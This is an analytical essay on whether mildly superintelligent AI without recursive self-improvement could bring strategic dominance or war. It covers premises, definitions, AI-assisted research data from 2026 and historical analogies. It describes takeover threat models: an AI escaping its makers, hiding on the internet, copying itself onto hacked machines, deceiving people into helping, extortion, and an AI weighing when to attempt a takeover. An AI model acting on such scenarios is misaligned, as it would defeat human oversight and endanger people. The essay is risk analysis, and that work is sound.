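# Strategic advantage and war from mildly superintelligent AI that does not improve itself

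## The scenario and the argument behind it

Mild superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans in many but not all kinds of mental work, by a margin small enough that it still needs time, materials and sometimes human help. Some writers on AI risk think such a system could gain a dominant position in the world, for its owner or for itself, without redesigning itself to be more capable. It might also start a war, either because rival powers fear what it will do or because each side relies on such a system to fight. The scenario differs from an older and better-known one, in which the danger comes from an AI that improves itself.

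### The self-improvement picture

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the older idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than any human could, and its successor would design better ones still. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It might produce rapid, runaway growth in ability, which Good called an "intelligence explosion".

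In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger described a path to an AI takeover, based on the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In their account, AI grows steadily more capable until one system can improve itself, perhaps with help from its makers at first. It then pulls ahead of every other system by many orders of magnitude, on some estimates within days or weeks. Along the way it turns against its makers, escapes their control and hides on the internet while it gathers strength. It ends as a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single power that governs the world. Yudkowsky treated a rapid rise to superintelligence as his "default scenario", according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described a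 superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A mildly superintelligent AI would exceed it by a smaller margin and in fewer areas.

An intelligence explosion would make the AI so much more capable than people that the details of how it would win hardly matter, and it would happen too fast for any rival to catch up. Anyone who argues without assuming an explosion needs another explanation of how the AI would win and why rivals wouldn't catch up first.

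A scenario without an intelligence explosion is worth considering because some people have always doubted that an explosion would happen. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts and again in person in 2011, and they later collected the exchange in a book. A reader whom Hanson persuades might conclude that AI poses no great danger of takeover, but the milder scenario gives a reason to question that inference.

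### Turchin's version

Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, described the scenario in a few paragraphs near the end of *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021). He had in mind what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called "prosaic" AI, which people build with known methods, without any new discovery about how intelligence works. Turchin put its ability at "100s or 1000s" of times the human level, though not trillions of times. He added that some of its abilities would not exceed the human level, so it might need people's help with many tasks, from manufacturing to programming.

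He did not say what quantity those multiples measure, and a thousandfold margin would not ordinarily be called mild. The AI's uneven abilities distinguish it more clearly from an AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion, because an AI that needs human programmers cannot carry out recursive self-improvement by itself.

In Turchin's account, the AI serves its owner by designing weapons (robots, biological agents, cyberweapons) and by planning strategy as skillfully as game-playing programs play games. If only one party has such a system, that party may gain power over the world. If two rivals each have one, they may fight a global war for dominance, which he expected to be fast and unstable. He thought the danger would remain even if both AIs stayed loyal to their makers, and that loyalty might not last. As the war sped up, the AI would have to make decisions too fast and complex to explain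 to anyone, and the humans nominally in charge would gradually lose control.

Earlier in the paper, Turchin explained why a state could make a modest AI formidable. An AI with access to a national surveillance system has less need to guess. It has no reason to escape from its makers if they already supply it with money and hardware, and nobody has to invent new weapons if the state already has nuclear ones. Turchin found this route plausible partly because it doesn't require what he called "less probable events", such as self-improvement.

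This argument is a sketch. Turchin noted that the losing side in an AI arms race might use nuclear weapons while it still could, but he did not explain how the winner would prevent that or estimate how large an advantage would be enough.

The scenario seems to date from the 2021 revision. Turchin writes in his opening note that he wrote the first version at the end of 2018, that it was published in the journal *Futures* in 2019 under a less sensational title, and that reviewers had advised him to remove concrete timing predictions, which might encourage states to pursue AI. The scenario does not appear in the manuscript of that article, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. The closest passage is Turchin's definition of dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, where he adds that whether it can improve itself is "not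 critical". He also listed a "US–China AI cold war" among measures that might reduce the risk, as one form that a balance between a few national AIs could take, but by 2021 he was treating rivalry between AI powers as a danger.

Some parts of the scenario predate the manuscript, which cites Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The entry describes a first powerful AI that runs on algorithms its builders understand, does not extensively modify itself, and gets its advantage from something like a very large cluster of computers. The builders deliberately limit its self-modification and monitor it continuously. In Turchin's scenario, a state with enemies controls a similar machine.

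### Earlier arguments that no explosion is needed

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, had made the general point six years before. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), she complained that sceptics dismissed AI safety because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion was relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to pose an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future) even if she had known that an explosion was impossible.

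She gave six reasons. Companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is a ceiling. An AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying in operation and acquiring resources. AI systems find unintended solutions. For example, researchers once set an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, and it produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required signal from nearby computers. Human values are hard to specify in code, and an AI that understood them perfectly might still not adopt them. Finally, an AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of hacked machines and would then be hard to shut down. She also answered the objection that slower progress would leave people time to stay in control. She argued that governments and universities are slow too, and might fail to keep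 up even if AI's rise took years.

Most of these reasons concern why an AI might want the wrong things. Only the incentives and self-copying relate to how it could prevail over people who opposed it, and self-copying makes an AI hard to remove but does not put it in control.

In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, LessWrong contributor AlexMennen (2017) compared two thresholds. An intelligence explosion starts when an AI surpasses human researchers at building AIs by enough. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority sufficient for complete world domination, when it surpasses humanity at shaping the world by enough. Which threshold an AI reaches first depends on its strengths. If AIs turn out to be better at taking over the world than at programming AIs, one can achieve domination without an intelligence explosion happening first.

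AlexMennen offered this as a plausibility argument. AIs could not yet program AIs well, so that task might prove unusually hard for them, and there was no strong reason to think world domination would be even harder. The observation about programming is now dated. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta, described self-improvement as a goal that currently excites the field, though one that may take time to achieve in full. The post's second point has held up better. An AI able to build a stronger successor might choose not to if it could not make the successor share its preferences. That obstacle is most serious for an AI with no explicit description of its own preferences, and AlexMennen noted that most AI of the time had none.

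The post also conceded that an AI that has not gone through an intelligence explosion would exceed humans by less. Its advantages would be less decisive, its attempts more likely to fail, and containment more likely to work. Because it would gain ground slowly, several AIs might come to outmatch humans without outmatching one another.

One commenter, Yosarian2, expected that AIs of roughly human level would be sold worldwide for many different purposes, so no single system would rule, and that people working with AIs might stay competitive with AIs alone for a significant time. AlexMennen acknowledged overlooking the point about many AIs and added a note. Another commenter, dogiv, objected that AI played well-defined strategy games well but handled real-world constraints badly, and that militaries were probably already using narrow AI to help human planners. An AI would need to be considerably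 superhuman to defeat people with such tools, dogiv argued, and without an intelligence explosion it would need a great deal of time and resources to get there.

Turchin replied in the same thread that an AI could hire humans to supply the intuition it lacked, much as Amazon's Mechanical Turk farms out small tasks to paid workers, and that mildly superhuman ability could come from simply accumulating hardware, training and knowledge. His reply explains how the AI might make up for its gaps, but not how it would beat opponents who already have human intuition and good software. A model of AI progress that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford put forward in 2019 also strengthens the objection. In that model, AI develops as a range of services, and strongly self-modifying agents would probably emerge in a world that already had superintelligent-level capabilities. A lone machine would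 then face defenders with many of the same capabilities.

### Owned AI and independent AI

The objection from tools assumes a contest between an AI and humanity. Turchin's scenario is mostly a contest between two groups of humans, one of which has the better AI, and in that contest the people with good tools are on the AI's side. It therefore helps to distinguish an owned AI, which serves the aims of a state or company, from an independent AI, which pursues its own aims against its makers' wishes.

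An owned AI begins with electricity, staff, legal protection and perhaps an army. It is vulnerable to its owner's rivals, who have tools of their own and may have nuclear weapons. An independent AI has to get all its resources by theft, persuasion or trade, and the people who run its computers can switch them off. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, write that the plausibility of AI surpassing human control "remains highly contested". The owned case does not depend on that dispute, because one state can dominate another without anyone losing control of an AI. One case can also turn into the other, as in Turchin's war, where an owned AI gradually becomes independent.

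### The argument as premises

Written out, the argument has four premises that lead to domination and a fifth that leads to war.

1. A mildly superintelligent AI can exist without recursive self-improvement.
2. Its abilities convert into power.
3. Its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the ability it has now, lasts long enough for the AI or its owner to use it.
4. The AI or its owner can overcome nuclear retaliation and the AI's dependence on hardware that humans run.
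5. Separately, rivals who expect all this may attack first, or the machines may escalate a conflict.

The case for premise 1 is that people can keep improving AI with AI's help, roughly what Weston and Foerster recommend as "co-improvement", until it exceeds human experts in many fields. This could happen without the AI ever taking over its own design. Premise 2, which dogiv attacked, concerns abilities such as weapons design and planning, and perhaps sheer numbers. Holden Karnofsky has argued on his blog Cold Takes that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something aimed them at that goal. Kaj Sotala has proposed a lower bar than world domination, which is an advantage large enough to cause a catastrophe. Yosarian2's world of many similar AIs directly challenges premise 3.

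What premise 4 requires depends on whether the AI has an owner or acts independently. An owner already controls the hardware and has to guard against the other side's missiles, while an independent AI first has to guard against the people who maintain its data centres.

Domination requires the first four premises together, so doubts about them compound. In symbols, with each probability conditional on the premises before it:

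P(domination) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

As an illustration, someone who gave each factor a probability of 70 per cent would put the probability of domination at about 24 per cent. If they gave premise 4 only 5 per cent, their estimate for domination could not exceed 5 per cent, however confident they were about the rest.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a shorter argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In its scheme, humanity survives in every story where one of those two claims fails. The argument fits an independent AI better than an owned one, because an owner could dominate the world without destroying humanity. "Extremely powerful" also combines most of what premises 1 to 4 separate, including how long a lead lasts and whether nuclear weapons cancel it.

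The war in premise 5 does not require extreme power, and it can happen even if premise 4 is false. Suppose that one state's AI could never find and disable another state's nuclear submarines, so domination is out of reach. The second state's leaders may not know that, and if they believe their submarines will be useless in two years, they have a reason to attack while the submarines still work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* allows for this kind of mistake when it says that a race for advanced AI can make international competition all-or-nothing, or merely make it look that way. It rates war as moderately plausible and high in severity. Machines that control weapons could similarly escalate a crisis by acting on a false estimate before anyone had time to check it.

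## What "mildly superintelligent" and "not self-improving" mean

The argument's first premise is that a mildly superintelligent AI can exist without recursive self-improvement. Writers use both terms loosely. Under the broadest definition of "self-improvement", the AI systems of 2026 already take part in it, so judging the premise requires tighter definitions.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

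In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided superhuman ability into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is much cleverer, roughly as a person is cleverer than a chimpanzee.

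Turchin's "100s or 1000s" of times the human level could refer to speed, number of minds, or quality. The first two can be measured, but quality has no agreed unit. A system that finishes a hundred hours' work in one hour is a hundred times as fast. A hundred copies of a mind will finish a job a hundred times sooner only if the job splits into parts that can be done at the same time.

The difficulty arises even in chess, which has a precise rating system. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a human champion is rated 2,800 and a program is rated 3,600. The program's rating is 1.29 times the champion's, but its odds of beating the champion are 10^(800/400), or 100 to 1. Someone could therefore describe the program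 as either 1.29 times or 100 times as good as the champion.

The size of an improvement in reliability also depends on how it is measured. A system that improves from 99 per cent correct to 99.9 per cent goes ten times as long between failures, but gets less than 1 per cent more answers right. Ord notes that a popular measure of AI progress, the research organisation METR's "time horizon", behaves somewhat like the time between failures. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. It could rise without limit while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks never tested.

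A single score also hides where a system fails. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) compared two AIs that might have the same average score: one completes ten moderately difficult tasks, and the other completes nine harder tasks but fails badly on a tenth. They concluded that intelligence is better described as a set of probabilities of success across all possible tasks. The difference between the two AIs would matter to anyone trying to dominate the world, because one bad failure could expose the plan.

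For these reasons, what an AI still depends on is a better test of mildness than a multiple of the human level. A mildly superintelligent AI may design a weapon faster than any human team, but it has to wait for someone to build and test the weapon.

### Four ways an AI gets better

"Not self-improving" describes how an AI gets better, and four cases are worth separating.

| Case | Who does the research | What can grow |
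|---|---|---|
| The owner copies a fixed model | Nobody | The number of copies, and their speed on better hardware |
| Engineers improve the model by hand | People | Quality as well, at the pace of human research |
| Engineers rely on AI to improve the model | People set the goals and AI does much of the work | Quality, at a faster pace |
| A closed loop runs without people | AI | Quality, as fast as computers and experiments allow |

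Copying a model or improving it by hand is not recursive self-improvement, while a closed loop is its purest form. Writers disagree about whether the term covers work by engineers who rely on AI. Ord uses it whether AI contributes a little or does all the work. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* reserves it for AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the term because some definitions would cover almost any technology that has ever helped to improve itself.

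The word "self" is also ambiguous. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected many separate automated AI tools to speed up AI research. The field as a whole could then improve recursively without any single system rewriting itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. This threshold is a more useful dividing line than the amount of human labour. Progress can be rapid below 1 if money and people are driving it, and a laboratory can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

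The scenario assumes that people remain necessary and that the number stays below 1. Engineers may use AI as much as they like within those limits. But a developer might exceed them without noticing, so nobody could be certain that a given AI belonged to this scenario until some time afterwards.

The distinction also affects owned and independent AI differently. An owner can use an AI while engineers build a better version. An AI that has escaped its makers no longer has those engineers. It can run more copies of itself if it finds enough computers, but to become smarter it has to hire people, deceive them into helping, or do the research alone, and the last is close to a closed loop.

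### How small gains might add up

Turchin and Denkenberger argued that an AI could become mildly superintelligent by combining many modest gains. They distinguished ordinary self-improvement, in which an AI changes itself to reach its goals better, from recursive self-improvement, in which earlier changes help produce later ones. Learning to play a game better would be ordinary self-improvement.

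They sorted the possible changes into levels. The lowest level is hardware. They guessed that faster processors might give an early AI a gain of two to five times, while more machines or specialised chips might give a hundred to a thousand times, if the AI could pay for them and wait for a factory to make them. The next level is learning, which includes reading, experiment and practice. They thought learning alone could be very powerful, and cited AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games after hours of playing against itself.

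Changes to code range from fixing bugs to replacing the central method by which the AI thinks. The gains from smaller changes tend to run out quickly (a compiler that optimises its own code gains about 20 per cent and then stops), while replacing the central method risks a crash. The highest-level changes are to the AI's goals. An AI can improve its plans by revising its intermediate goals, but changing its final goal would be hazardous from its own point of view. An AI could also gain money, allies or extra copies of itself without becoming more intelligent.

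The argument then turns on multiplication. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that returns at each level diminish, roughly as a logarithm, but that gains at different levels multiply. They counted about 30 sublevels. If each gave only a doubling, the total would be

2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion.

An AI that started at the level of one person would end up equal to about a billion people, which they regarded as a weak form of superintelligence. They found some support in computer chess, where adding processors and making each one faster both bring diminishing returns, but the two effects multiply when combined.

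The total depends heavily on the assumed gain from each sublevel and on how many sublevels are independent. If each of the 30 sublevels gave a gain of 20 per cent instead of a doubling, the product would be about 240, and with gains of 10 per cent it would be about 17. If only ten sublevels were independent and each gave a doubling, the product would be 1,024, which is within Turchin's later range.

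Gains also don't always multiply. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add together. If each needs one unit of computing, then even if AI reduces one of them to zero, the total only falls from two units to one and overall efficiency only doubles. Turchin and Denkenberger's list probably contains several such pairs, since faster learning is of little use to a system that doesn't yet have the chips it needs.

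Their argument therefore makes mild superintelligence without recursive self-improvement plausible, but the billionfold figure deserves little weight. The largest early gains on their list come from hardware and learning, and developers already spend heavily on both.

### The laboratories of 2026

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

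Those figures measure output, not who directs the work. Anthropic reported that people in engineering still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude's judgement in choosing goals still fell well short in both engineering and research. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process to match, because the remaining human steps slow it down. Anthropic had already found that its engineers' code review was becoming a bottleneck.

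Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this feedback can sustain its own acceleration. In their model it can if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1.

Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. The other two terms cover how better algorithms lead to better AI and how better AI leads to more research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents was about 9 per cent.

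That is six-tenths of the threshold. If each gain leads to a further gain six-tenths its size, the total gain is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 times the original. Progress would be faster than people could manage alone, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. The estimate rests partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which people often overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

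This evidence suggests that engineers at leading developers rely heavily on AI, but that the loop is not yet closed. The systems are also uneven in ability, as the definition of mild superintelligence requires. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, but the comparison with the human is like for like.

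The same models are less impressive at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked the models for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 per cent of the time. This sample favoured the AI because Anthropic had picked human mistakes. In 127 other moments when the human had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

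In another experiment that showed both patterns, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An AI like this greatly outperforms experts, but it depends on them to tell it what counts as success.

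### Would the mild stage be brief?

The main objection to the scenario, based on Good's argument, is that an AI able to do all this might build a much stronger successor within months. The mild stage would then be too short to matter, and people would be better off worrying about an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's report supports part of this objection. Anthropic argued that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. AI may also acquire research judgement in time, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. Anthropic considered the trend unlikely to stall, though it expected people to keep setting the direction of research for now.

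Limited computing power is one of several things that could slow the process down. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. An AI with excellent ideas would still have to wait for computers to test them on. A new chip factory takes about three years to build and requires human workers.

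The need for testing also constrains self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger reported a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a program is 1 per cent better. The number is probably higher. If no games are drawn, a score of 5,050 to 4,950 is one standard deviation from an even result, and it would take about 40,000 games to reach two. An improvement half as large would take four times as many games to confirm. Chess games are easy to run, but an AI would have no such convenient test of whether its successor was better at strategy or still shared its goals.

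Returns may also diminish. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas get harder to find, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. The argument about linear gains is weaker than it looks, because whether returns seem to diminish depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, for example, linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning.

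Ord's paper avoids much of that problem by looking at time. He calls the time from one AI to its improved successor the generation time. For ability to become infinite in a finite time, as it does in some models of an intelligence explosion, there must be infinitely many generations before some date, so the generation times must have a finite sum. If each generation takes half as long as the last (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the total is 1 and the model explodes. If the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no such explosion, however much each generation improves on the last.

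Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably".

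The scenario could become more likely if AI progress levelled off. An AI might run out of suitable training data, or reach the limits of its basic design, while still only somewhat above the human level. Even a closed loop would then leave the world with a mildly superintelligent AI, perhaps for many years.

But ruling out an explosion doesn't make the mild stage long. Ord notes that AI research running at ten times its human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year, with no change in the shape of the curve. Suppose that human researchers alone would need W years to take AI from the bottom of the mild range to the top, and that AI multiplies their pace by s. The stage then lasts

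W / s years.

Nobody has measured W. If it were five years, a doubled pace would leave two and a half years, a tenfold pace six months, and a fiftyfold pace about five weeks.

An AI might also have reasons to remain mild. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote out the choice for an AI that wants to take over and cares only about its chance of success. It should act without recursive self-improvement if

P(success now) > P(success after improvement) × P(improvement does not destroy it).

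If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success now and an 80 per cent chance after improving itself, but only a 30 per cent chance of surviving the improvement, it should act now, because waiting gives it a 24 per cent chance overall (0.8 × 0.3). An owner that doubts it could control the next version of its AI faces a similar choice. Deciding not to improve the AI would matter less if a rival were willing to take the risk.

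The stage must last long enough for the AI or its owner to turn ability into power, and how long that takes depends on what they want to do. A plan that needs a new chip factory takes at least three years, so with W at five years, the stage would end too soon if AI sped up research by more than about 1.7 times. A plan that uses computers and weapons a state already owns might take months, and could fit into the stage even at ten times the human pace. At fifty times the human pace, only an attack prepared in advance would fit. A war that starts because one state fears another's AI needs even less time, since leaders who expect such a system next year can attack before it exists.

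## Degrees of strategic advantage

The argument's second premise is that an AI's abilities give it power. "Power" could mean the ability to kill millions of people, to defeat a rival state or to govern the whole world, and a mildly superintelligent AI might have the first ability without coming close to the last. Writers on AI use a separate term for each.

### Dominating the world and wrecking it

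Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Whoever has one could set up a singleton, or single world power. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from being willing to use it, so a state that could take over the world but chose not to would still have it.

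Sotala thought this bar was too high for a study of danger. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, his summary of a longer book chapter, defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe is serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

The second term is needed because Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" leaves out one kind of catastrophe. Suppose an AI destroys civilisation, but its attack also cuts off the electricity it runs on, so the AI is destroyed too. It never dominated anything, so by Bostrom's definition it had no decisive advantage, even though the result is a catastrophe.

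The chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), gives a further reason. If researchers study only AIs that could take over the world, anyone who concludes that no AI could do so will think the subject irrelevant. A defence might also prevent a takeover but fail to prevent ten million deaths.

An AI with a major advantage might also prefer extortion to attack, threatening limited harm to obtain resources or concessions. Sotala thought this could make sense if the AI believed nobody could trace it, had allies to protect it, or controlled an organisation that nobody could attack without enormous harm to bystanders.

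### Defeating other states

Writing about states often uses a narrower idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in *The free world must prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the military half of this claim. It uses "decisive military advantage" for what the first state to develop superintelligence would supposedly gain over states without it, and gives two conditions for this advantage.

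The state's military capability must improve in a sudden leap. If it improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep up, or attack the leading project before it succeeds. The new capability must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether AI could do that.

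Katzke and Futerman's condition about a sudden leap applies to military capability and not to the AI itself, so it could be met even without an intelligence explosion, when AI presumably improves at a steadier pace. A steadily improving AI could still help to invent one weapon that suddenly changed the balance of power, much as years of ordinary physics led to the atomic bomb.

### Three distinctions

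The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Destruction can be a single act, whereas a ruler has to stay safe from everyone who wants to remove it. Two enemies can each have the power to destroy the other, so both can hold a major strategic advantage at the same time, but only one can hold a decisive advantage.

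The degree of advantage also depends on how far behind rivals are, and on whether the advantage is over one rival or all of them combined. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors who have today's AI, but not over those only slightly behind. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale requires a state to disable the nuclear arsenals of all other states at once, not just its main enemy's, without suffering unacceptable damage.

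In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace (2014) hosted, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A thousandfold increase is within the range Turchin gave for his AI.

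The starting point makes a great difference. Suppose that a project has resources B, the rest of the world can bring resources R against it, and AI multiplies the project's productivity by m and everyone else's by n. The project outproduces its opponents only if

m / n > R / B.

With R at $10 trillion and B at $1 billion, the project needs a 10,000-fold relative gain. If B is $1 trillion, as it might be for a large state, a tenfold gain is enough. But if the other states' AI makes them five times as productive, the large state has to become more than 50 times as productive. The same AI could therefore give a superpower an advantage that it could not give a company.

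Production is only a rough guide to power. Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project would not have to outproduce the whole economy if it could overcome the world's armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war or theft. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by states than to get away with plundering the world.

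Finally, an advantage may be temporary or permanent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) strictly define decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get its way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, and add that rivals might expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strength, which would make even an American advantage of this kind temporary.

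A temporary advantage can become permanent if its holder uses it to stop rivals from developing stronger technology. Pimpale's own definition requires the ability to do this to all rivals while continuing one's own development. An actor that could keep this up would eventually dominate, even if its initial lead was small. It might not have to fight to do so, and Pimpale gives the example of an enforceable treaty that creates a single international AI project and severely punishes any country that defects, which would give the advantage to the project's leaders.

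Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale requires "plausible political will" for a decisive advantage. A terrorist group might accept a biological weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a few people who were immune, but a democracy would not. In his view, the weapon could therefore give a decisive advantage to the group but not to the democracy. This definition helps predict what people will do, but it makes the advantage depend on who is in office. Bostrom's separation of ability from will is more informative for rivals judging whether they are safe, since a new government may want different things.

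### Three hard cases

The table applies the definitions to two episodes from history and one standing danger.

| Case | Major strategic advantage | Decisive military advantage | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | Yes, if a wider war followed | Disputed | Disputed on Bostrom's definition, no on the stricter ones |
| The Spanish conquests in the Americas | Yes, mainly through disease | Yes, over the empires they conquered | No |
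| An officer with authority over a nuclear arsenal | Yes | No | No |

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes one option it had: build up its arsenal, threaten a first strike and make itself an unchallengeable world government. Some senior American officers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no practical means of striking back, a period that lasted into the mid-1950s according to Pimpale. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill.

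Whether such a war would have succeeded is uncertain. JoshuaFox, a participant in KatjaGrace's discussion, thought the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer thought that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and might have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. A commenter in another online discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought the United States probably did have a decisive advantage, and could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but "didn't push it".

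Lumifer's objection is serious, although these are forum arguments rather than historical research. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed about 200,000 people on the higher estimates. At that rate, killing ten million would have taken about a hundred bombs, and the United States had only a few in the first year. Bombing alone would at first have fallen short of Sotala's threshold, though another European war could easily have passed it. The American nuclear monopoly does not meet Patell and Guest's definition because it did not last, or Pimpale's because the United States lacked the will to exploit it. Katzke and Futerman say the argument for racing depends on superintelligence shifting the balance of power at once, as nuclear weapons did. But even nuclear weapons may not have enabled their first owner to impose its will.

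The Spanish conquests look more decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks and others, who suggest that a state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals much as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. JoshuaFox made a similar comparison, pointing out that twice, a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions.

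Other participants replied that the Spaniards had taken leaders hostage and carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a fair reply about how an AI might take over, but it means the few hundred men did not win by their own superiority. A mildly superintelligent AI in their place would need a population that was already divided and willing to help.

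The conquests let Spain rule an empire on the American mainland for about three centuries. Most modern estimates of the deaths that followed, chiefly from disease, are far above ten million, although the Spaniards could not aim the diseases and did not understand them. But Spain never dominated its European rivals, who had similar ships and guns. Its advantage was over opponents who had no warning and no time to copy its weapons. Two rival AI powers that watch each other closely would not be in that position.

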